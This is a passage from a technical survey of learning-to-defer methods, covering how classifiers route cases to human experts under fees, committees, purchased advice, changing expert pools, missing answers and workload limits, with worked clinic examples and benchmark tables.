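The predictor's part of the loss does not depend on the experts. If the labels and the experts had separate networks, the predictor would be the same as in ordinary training, and the rest of the method would be the separate cost estimation described earlier. In the two-region example, the predictor would choose "always 1", as the first stage does. Training everything at once still lets the tasks share layers, but it loses the specialisation that was the main reason for joint training.

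The one-stage system estimates its own accuracy from its highest label probability, whereas a two-stage system can learn the frozen model's error rate from held-out records. If the one-stage system is overconfident, it keeps too many cases instead of deferring them to experts.

The one-vs-all loss also has independent scores, but its error on ImageNet rose to 66.56 percent with 20 experts, so independent scores are not enough when they are computed from shared layers. The 2026 loss divides the experts' terms by $J$, so their total weight need not grow as experts are added. This may matter as much as the separate scores. The paper does not compare its method with a two-stage system.

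### Alternating between the two

Another way to specialise the predictor is to alternate between training it and training the deferral rule. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, first gave a test for when this can help. At the parameters that work best when the model answers every input, the average loss gradient over all inputs is zero. If the average over the deferred inputs is not zero, the average over the kept inputs is not zero either, so a small change in the parameters will improve the model on the inputs it keeps.

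Their algorithm starts with a model trained on all records and a limit $b$ on the share of cases that people can handle. It ranks the records by the model's loss minus the human's and sets aside those where the human has the greatest advantage, up to the limit. It continues training the model on the rest, then repeats the process. After the last round, it freezes the model and fits a deferral rule to imitate the final division of records between the model and the human, so the result is a two-stage system with a specialised predictor.

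With small enough steps, every round lowers the expected loss under the ideal division of cases. That doesn't guarantee a good end point. In the two-region example, "always 1" keeps region A and defers region B. Retraining on region A selects "always 1" again, and the cost stays at 0.2. For convex losses, Okati and colleagues prove that the final excess is at most

$$\frac{4H^2\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2(1-b)^2},$$

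where $H$ limits how fast the loss can change and the two $\Lambda$ values limit its curvature. If all three equal 1 and people handle half of the cases, the bound is 16, too large to be useful for losses of ordinary size.

Another problem is that the algorithm uses the true answers to divide the training records, but the deferral rule has no access to them. The model may stop learning from a record that it got wrong by chance, and then have to answer similar inputs later. In tests by Mozannar and colleagues, alternating training was less accurate than comparing separate error estimates on eight of the nine human tasks and tied on the other. They caution that the method is designed to use probabilities for the human's answers, and their data contained only the answers.

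### Correcting the rule afterwards

Narasimhan and colleagues wanted to keep the benefits of joint training without the damage from fees. They proposed two methods that both set the fee to zero while training the predictor.

The first, *threshold correction*, estimates the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error. When a case arrives, the system adds the fee to the expert's estimated chance of error and defers if the model's is at least as high. The estimates come from a softmax over the labels combined with a yes-or-no score for the expert. With the logistic loss and no fee, the training loss is exactly $L_{\text{sep}}$ for one expert and $\lambda=1$. The 2026 loss thus extends a 2022 loss to several experts.

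The second method, *post-hoc training*, fits the predictor with the shared-softmax loss at zero fee, freezes the label scores and then trains only the deferral score $f$. Its logistic version uses the two-agent loss that Mao and colleagues analysed in 2025. When this loss is at its minimum, the sigmoid of $f$ equals the model's expected cost divided by the sum of the model's and the expert's expected costs. For the clinic's unpigmented lesions, with the dermatologist as the only expert, this is $0.40/0.65\approx0.62$, which is above one half, so the system defers.

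On three image datasets, both methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few cases. Threshold correction was slightly better there, but post-hoc training did better on artificial data with linear models, which could not estimate the label probabilities well.

#### Was this already two-stage deferral?

Montreuil and colleagues count the 2022 work as two-stage learning to defer. In their survey of earlier work, Mao and colleagues list it separately from their own two-stage framework, as a correction for joint losses that underfit. They also say that it does not apply to an ordinary pretrained model.

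The 2022 paper supports each side on a different point. In the experiments, the researchers first fitted a predictor with a joint loss, using the expert's answers, and then started post-hoc training from it. Someone who receives a finished model cannot repeat that first step. But the second step needs only the costs of the frozen model and the expert. The formula for its optimal rule and the accompanying error bound both hold for any base classifier. The bound adds the classifier's excess error to that of the rule. The paper also states that the method can use the scores of any base classifier. With one expert, the second step is therefore full two-stage deferral, even though the researchers tested it on a specially trained predictor.

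Mao and colleagues have the better claim to credit for the case with several experts. The 2022 paper only sketches this case as a chain of models, each with its own deferral score, in which the first model that does not defer gives the answer. It gives neither a loss for choosing among all experts at once nor a guarantee for the chain, both of which Mao and colleagues supplied in their 2023 paper.

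### When the expert is the part that can still change

Sometimes the base predictor is fixed and developers can train the expert. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings*, consider a model that is already installed on people's devices and hard to update. They train a larger model on a server, together with a rule on the device that decides when to call it.

If an error counts as 1 and calling the server costs $\beta$, the ideal server model returns the most likely label. The device should keep the input if

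$$\eta_{g(x)}(x)\;>\;\max_k\eta_k(x)-\beta.$$

With a fee of 0.05, it keeps its own label unless another one is at least five percentage points more likely. Wu and colleagues also considered training all three parts together. If each could be any function, the model on the device would become as good as the one on the server, so the system would never call the server.

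## Several experts per input, changing pools and missing cost data

The two-stage procedure sends each case to one agent from a fixed pool. It learns from records that include every agent's answer, and it sets no limit on how many cases an expert receives. Clinics rarely work like this. Specialists discuss difficult cancer cases as a group, doctors work in shifts, and few of them have time to label a training set.

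### Consulting several agents at once

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, let the deferral rule choose the $k$ agents with the highest scores. Their loss is the total cost of the chosen agents. With $A_k(x)$ for the chosen set,

$$\ell_k=\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j\,1[j\in A_k(x)].$$

The best set contains the $k$ agents with the lowest expected costs, so a single ranking serves every value of $k$. (For a frozen predictor, the published lemma needs the same correction as the earlier one, with the predictor's own expected cost in place of the infimum.)

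Training doesn't change either. The derivation of the $\tau$-weighted loss extends to

$$\ell_k=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,1[j\notin A_k(x)]-(J-k)\,T.$$

The rule cannot affect the last term, and the weights $\tau_j$ do not depend on $k$. Developers can therefore train once with the $\tau$-weighted loss and decide later how many agents to consult. But the guarantee weakens as $k$ grows. For the logistic loss, the second-stage term of the bound is $k\sqrt{2J\,\mathbb E[T]\,t}$, $k$ times the term for a single agent.

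For the melanoma patient in the first example, consulting both the model and the dermatologist costs $1+0.20=1.20$. This total includes the full cost of the model's mistake, even if the clinic would follow the dermatologist. Because no cost is negative, increasing $k$ never lowers the total, so minimizing this loss never requires asking a second agent. The benefit of a committee comes from its combined answer, which the loss leaves out.

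#### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three experts each misjudge 20 percent of some kind of lesion, and the clinic follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\,(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3=0.096+0.008=0.104.$$

Three opinions nearly halve the error. But if each expert charges 0.05, the three cost $0.104+0.15=0.254$, while one costs $0.20+0.05=0.25$, so the fees have used up the gain. When the experts make the same mistakes, even lower fees are enough to do this:

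| How the three experts' errors are related | Majority error | Fee per expert above which one expert is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Never two wrong on the same case | 0 | 0.100 |
| Independent | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| Half of each expert's errors common to all three, the rest independent | 0.131 | 0.035 |
| Always wrong together | 0.200 | 0 |
| Always exactly two wrong together | 0.300 | one is always cheaper |

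The summed loss without fees is 0.60 in every row, so it cannot tell a useful committee from a harmful one.

Asking the experts one at a time can restore the gain. If the first two agree, the third can't change the majority. With independent errors, the first two disagree on 32 percent of cases, so the clinic needs 2.32 opinions on average, at a cost of $0.104+2.32\times0.05=0.22$. The method of Montreuil and colleagues can't save the third fee this way because it fixes the number of agents before any of them answers.

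Shared errors also affect which experts belong on a committee. Suppose three experts make the same mistakes, on 20 percent of cases, and two others err independently on 25 percent. Ranking by cost selects the first three, whose majority vote is wrong on 20 percent of cases. A committee of one of them and the two independent experts would be wrong on only 13.75 percent.

#### Choosing the number of agents

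After training the ranking, Montreuil and colleagues train a second function that picks the number of agents $v$ for each input. Its cost is

$$d(A_v(x),y)+\lambda\,\xi\Big(\sum_{j\in A_v(x)}\beta_j\Big),$$

where $d$ is the error of the combined answer, $\xi$ is a function that never decreases, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the fees. The researchers rescale this cost and use the one-minus-cost loss, with the $J+1$ possible sizes in place of the agents. Because $d$ measures the actual vote, this step takes account of shared errors. The function can learn to stop at one expert where the others would repeat the same mistake. It can't skip the second expert in the ranking to reach a more independent third.

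The system combines labels by a majority vote or a vote weighted by the agents' shares $s_j$, and numbers by a plain or weighted average. Montreuil and colleagues also report the error of the best answer in the chosen set. A real system could not achieve this error, because it cannot identify the best answer. Adding an agent can never increase this error.

They tested two-stage regression on California house values, with six neural networks trained on different, partly overlapping regions. The networks' root mean squared errors ranged from 15.72 to 40.26 on the reported scale. When only the best answer among the consulted networks counted, learning how many to consult for each input gave an error of 6.23, with an average of 4.77 networks and 0.156 in fees. Consulting all six gave an error of 6.21 and 0.20 in fees. In the more realistic test, which averages the answers, the learned number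 gave an error of 8.53 with 0.095 in fees, while a fixed number gave an error of 10.08. Choosing the number matters more in this test because networks trained on the wrong region pull the average away from the true value.

On the house-number digits of SVHN, six small networks were right 55.5 to 66.7 percent of the time on their own, and a weighted vote among a learned number of them was right 71.6 percent of the time. Consulting too many of them lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100, adding experts did not lower accuracy. Five of the agents were simulated experts who were right 94 percent of the time on the classes they knew and guessed on the others. Independent guesses among 100 labels rarely coincide, so they seldom outvote a correct answer. People who find the same images hard would be more likely to make the same mistakes and outvote a correct answer.

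### Choosing what information to send

In their 2026 work on expert-conditional advice, Montreuil and colleagues return to one expert per input but let the system buy information for that expert. The rule chooses an expert $j$ and a source of advice $a$ together, before seeing the advice. The cost is

$$c_{j,a}=\text{error of expert } j \text{ with advice } a+\beta_j+\gamma_a,$$

where $\gamma_a$ is the price of the advice, and $a=0$ means no advice, at no charge. The optimal rule picks the pair with the lowest expected cost.

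For the clinic's unpigmented lesions, the expected costs are 0.35 for the general doctor and 0.25 for the dermatologist. Suppose a magnified photograph costs 0.05 and reduces the general doctor's error from 0.30 to 0.10, but the dermatologist's only from 0.05 to 0.04. With the photograph, their expected costs are 0.20 and 0.29. The general doctor with the photograph is now the best choice, although the dermatologist was the better choice without it.

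Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural design can fail even with unlimited data. The design trains one function to choose the expert and another to choose the advice, and multiplies their losses. Suppose expert 1 costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. If both losses are exponential, the lowest advice loss for an expert that costs $u$ without advice and $v$ with it is $2\sqrt{uv}$. This is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so the trained system chooses expert 2 at a cost of 0.20 over expert 1 at 0.10, because expert 1's loss is raised by the high cost of advice that the system would never use.

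Treating every pair of expert and advice as a separate agent avoids this problem, but then every training record must include all the advice. If developers buy a source for only half of the records, they can count the records with that source double and the rest as zero. The estimated cost is then right on average, but it varies with the number of purchases, even when the expert is always correct.

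The researchers reduce this noise by using a reference expert who works without advice, so every labelled record shows whether that expert was wrong. For each other pair, they estimate one error rate for cases where the reference is right and another for cases where it is wrong. If the reference errs on 20 percent of cases, and a pair's error rate is 0.1 when the reference is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, the pair's overall error is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.20$. The researchers can use every labelled record to estimate the reference's error rate, and they need purchased advice only for the other two rates. In a simulation with advice on a quarter of the records, this method reduced the variance by 47.5 percent compared with averaging only the records that had advice.

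The method had the lowest average loss at every advice price in two tests, though by small margins. In FEVER, three language models judge factual claims, and the advice consists of retrieved passages. At the highest price, the loss was 0.576, compared with 0.584 when every pair counted as a separate agent. In a fraud-detection test, a typical comparison was 0.253 against 0.258. The researchers used the evaluation data to choose settings, which probably makes all these losses slightly too low.

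How developers divided their purchases among records mattered about as much. With 8,000 purchases in the fraud test, buying some advice for many records gave a loss of 0.256, while buying advice from all four sources for fewer records gave 0.263. Covering more records was better at all nine budgets on FEVER and at eight of nine on the fraud data.

### When experts come and go

Changing the pool of experts normally requires new records and a new fit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that learns while it works. In each round, the system receives an input and a list of available experts, and either labels the input itself or asks one of them. The method is one-stage because the system learns to label inputs during this same process.

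The system receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right and what the expert cost. This feedback doesn't include what the other experts would have said, and a wrong label doesn't reveal the correct one unless there were only two options. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*. It requires far less information than the cost table of the two-stage procedure, but someone still has to establish whether each answer was right, for instance with a biopsy.

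With so little feedback, the system has to try options that look inferior. In round $t$, the basic version picks at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half. This probability is 10 percent in round 1,000 and 1 percent in round 1,000,000. The random choice covers labels as well as experts, so a clinic using it would give some patients a random diagnosis. A two-stage version could randomize only the choice of agent.

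#### The regret guarantee

*Regret* is the system's total expected cost minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, here a linear one. After $M$ rounds, Dang and colleagues bound the expected regret by a quantity of order

$$(B N^{3/2}\rho+1)\,M^{2/3},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and experts together, and $B$ and $\rho$ limit the size of the rule's weights and of the inputs. The average excess cost per round therefore shrinks like $M^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

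The inputs, the duty list and the experts' reliability may change in any way, as long as the changes do not depend on the system's random choices. A more demanding assumption is that the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero for the linear rules. The three-number example showed how a limited class can violate such a condition.

Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of order $\sqrt M$, if in every round a single option holds at least $1-1/\sqrt M$ of the total target weight. The labels' weights add up to 1 and an expert's weight is at most 1, so no expert can hold more than half of the total. The leading option must therefore be a label, and the experts' combined weight must be close to zero. This almost excludes useful experts, because every available expert would have to be nearly always wrong or extremely expensive. Dang and colleagues present the condition as a theoretical case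 and do not claim that their experiments satisfy it.

#### The news experiment

The main test used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. At the start, each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two. Their specialities then drifted while their availability changed. One expert's speciality moved from the first two categories to the last two. The system's accuracy rose during the drift, and the experts were usually right on the cases it gave them. The exploration rate in this test made about 6 percent of all choices random. The experiment used a different step-size rule from the one in the proof, so it does not directly test the guarantee.

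Another test used recorded human answers to the CIFAR-10 images. The learned rule had a lower loss and a higher accuracy than a rule based on confidence. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the system learns to correct an expert's answer instead of simply adopting it.

### Changing data and tampered inputs

A fixed pool can also become unreliable when the data change. If the clinic buys a new camera, the model may lose accuracy on its pictures while the doctors do not. A rule trained on the old costs would then leave too many cases to the model. The time-series method described earlier handles such shifts but needs much more feedback than the bandit method.

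Someone who deliberately alters an input slightly may be able to send it to a different agent without changing any agent's answer. A spammer could try to steer a post to the least careful moderator, or a competitor could send every query to the most expensive model. Making the base predictor robust doesn't prevent this, because the deferral rule is a separate function with its own weaknesses. SARD, the 2025 training method mentioned earlier, is designed to counter such attacks.

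An attacker can redirect a case more easily when the agents' scores are close together or when the difference between them changes quickly with the input. When the model is right and two experts are wrong, the $\tau$-weighted loss has a target difference of 0.69. If the difference changes by at most 1 per unit of alteration to the input, no alteration smaller than 0.69 can redirect the case. With ten wrong experts, the target difference is only 0.11, so a large pool can make the rule easier to attack.

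### Records with missing expert answers

Complete records quickly become rare as the pool grows. If each of eight people answers a random 30 percent of the cases, only about one case in 15,000 has answers from all eight, so training only on complete records is impractical.

Developers who estimate each expert's cost separately can handle missing data simply, by fitting each expert's error on the records that expert answered. This works if, among cases with the same input, whether the expert answered is unrelated to whether they would have been right. A clinic's archive may violate this condition. If doctors sent the dermatologist only the lesions that felt suspicious to the touch, the dermatologist's recorded error rate describes those lesions and not all lesions that look the same in a photograph. With the weighted losses, developers can divide each available term by the probability that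 the expert answered, but this adds the same kind of noise as missing advice.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, fill the gaps while they train the rule. A separate network for each expert predicts that expert's answers, and a gating network, which serves as the deferral rule, gives every agent a probability. Training repeats two steps:

1. Using the current networks and the true label, it estimates the missing answers and how much each agent deserves the case.
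2. It refits all the networks to these estimates and to the recorded answers.

Suppose the gating network gives the model, doctor 1 and doctor 2 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a melanoma. The model gives melanoma a probability of 0.2, doctor 1 called it harmless, and doctor 2 did not answer but had an estimated 0.9 probability of recognising it. Multiplying each gating probability by the probability that the model or doctor is correct gives 0.10, 0 and 0.18, which rescale to 0.36, 0 and 0.64. The next refit therefore moves such cases towards doctor 2. The method uses an approximation to this calculation. Developers can also train the model separately and treat it as one more fixed agent, which makes the method two-stage.

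An earlier approach, by Hemmer and colleagues in 2023, trains a model of each expert, uses it to fill in that expert's missing answers, and then trains the deferral system on the completed records. Mistakes in the filled-in answers carry over into the deferral system. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with two versions of this approach and with a simple method that ignores missing answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all shares of cases that the model might handle. The experts are simulated for CIFAR-100 and human for the other datasets.

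| Data | Experts | Answers missing (%) | Ignoring gaps | Filling gaps first (better version) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0 | 75.38 | 75.38 | 75.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 30 | 72.80 | 67.39 | 73.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 70 | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Chest X-rays | 1 | 20 | 91.79 | 92.26 | 93.40 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 0 | 89.49 | 89.49 | 89.49 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 30 | 87.48 | 86.90 | 90.50 |
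| Chaoyang | 2 | 70 | 87.09 | 87.11 | 88.41 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 0 | 79.58 | 79.58 | 79.58 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 30 | 79.67 | 81.87 | 83.48 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 70 | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

The new method did best whenever answers were missing. But its accuracy with 30 percent of the answers missing was higher than with none missing, by 3.9 points on MiceBone and 1.0 point on Chaoyang. Removing answers cannot add information, so some of the advantage must come from something other than filling gaps. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people's accuracy differed between the training and test images. The simple method relied on one person when the MiceBone records were complete and on another when 70 percent of the answers were missing. Modelling each expert with a network may reduce the effect of such chance differences.

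The method needs one network per expert, so its memory use and computing time grow with the pool. Other work further reduces the need for experts' answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) learns each expert's behaviour from a few examples and generates the remaining labels. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a rule that requires no training and uses *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

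People may also give different answers to the same photograph on different days. As with language models whose answers vary, averaging the recorded costs over many similar cases accounts for this variation. Asking each expert about some cases twice would also help distinguish inconsistency from a persistent weakness on certain kinds of cases.

### Experts with limited hours

A deferral rule that minimises cost tends to overload the best expert. Nguyen and colleagues cite the case of a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. They argue that fees are a poor remedy, because radiologists earn similar salaries and finding fees that balance the work takes many attempts. Penalising the distance from a target workload was no easier to tune. They wanted the model to answer 20 percent of the CIFAR-100 images, but it answered none with a penalty weight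 of 1 and all of them with a weight of 50.

A common alternative sorts the test cases by deferral score and sends the highest-scoring ones to the expert. This requires having all the cases before deciding any of them, which is impossible when patients arrive one at a time. A clinic could instead set a score threshold using last month's patients, as long as this month's are similar.

Nguyen and colleagues enforce the limits during training. The first of the two training steps keeps every agent's average share of the cases between a lower and an upper limit while changing the shares as little as possible. To do this, it multiplies each agent's shares by a factor that is the same for all records, then rescales the shares to add up to one. An overloaded expert gets a low factor, which works much like a penalty for consulting that expert. Training increases the penalty until the workload fits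 the expert's hours, so developers don't have to guess it.

They tested the limits on Chaoyang with half of each expert's answers missing. The model was right on 82 percent of the images, and the three human experts were right on 91, 87 and 99 percent. The table shows who handled the test images.

| Experts | Workload | Model (%) | Expert 1 (%) | Expert 2 (%) | Expert 3 (%) | System accuracy (%) |
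|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limits on experts | 53.8 | 31.3 | 14.9 | – | 90.13 |
| 2 | equal | 54.7 | 24.9 | 20.4 | – | 89.69 |
| 3 | no limits on experts | 25.1 | 16.5 | 12.1 | 46.3 | 97.42 |
| 3 | equal | 24.1 | 26.5 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 96.35 |

Equal workloads lowered accuracy by 0.44 points with two experts and 1.07 points with three. The limits apply to the training records, so the workloads on new cases match them only roughly. In the second row, expert 2 should have received 25 percent of the images but received 20.4 percent. With three experts, sending every image to expert 3 would have been more accurate than any of these systems, so the main reason to involve anyone else is to spread the workload.

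On MiceBone, equal workloads made the system more accurate because they stopped it from relying on the person who happened to do best on the training images. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also addresses workload limits.

These tests measure what is lost by spreading the work but not what is gained, because the people had given their answers beforehand and couldn't tire when the rule sent them more cases. If an expert's error rate rises with the number of cases, the cost of each case depends on all the others that day, and choosing the lowest-cost agent for each case separately is no longer optimal.

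### How much of the evidence comes from people

Most experiments with several experts use no human answers. Of twelve papers, from the 2023 image test of Mao and colleagues to the 2026 work on advice, eight use only simulated experts or other trained models. These eight include the papers on regression, combined tasks, question answering and top-$k$ deferral.

The other four papers include answers recorded from people, but they share most of their data. The papers by Liu and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues both use MiceBone and Chaoyang. The papers by Dang and colleagues and by Montreuil and colleagues (on separate scores) both use the human answers to CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues also use the chest X-rays, which have only one expert. The human evidence in these papers on choosing among several experts therefore comes from three image collections. The nine human tasks in the work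 of Mozannar and colleagues also use recorded answers, but with a single expert.

None of the twelve papers tested a rule that sent cases to people as they worked. Recorded answers show how well a person judged an ordinary mix of cases, but deferral changes the mix. A doctor who receives only the photographs that are difficult for the model may look at them longer, or may come to expect melanomas and diagnose too many. The expert's costs would then depend on the deferral rule, and a rule trained on old answers could rely on the wrong costs from the first day. These costs are even harder to estimate when human and model judgments are combined, as in the work of Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues on human–AI cooperation under a limit on the cost of human involvement.
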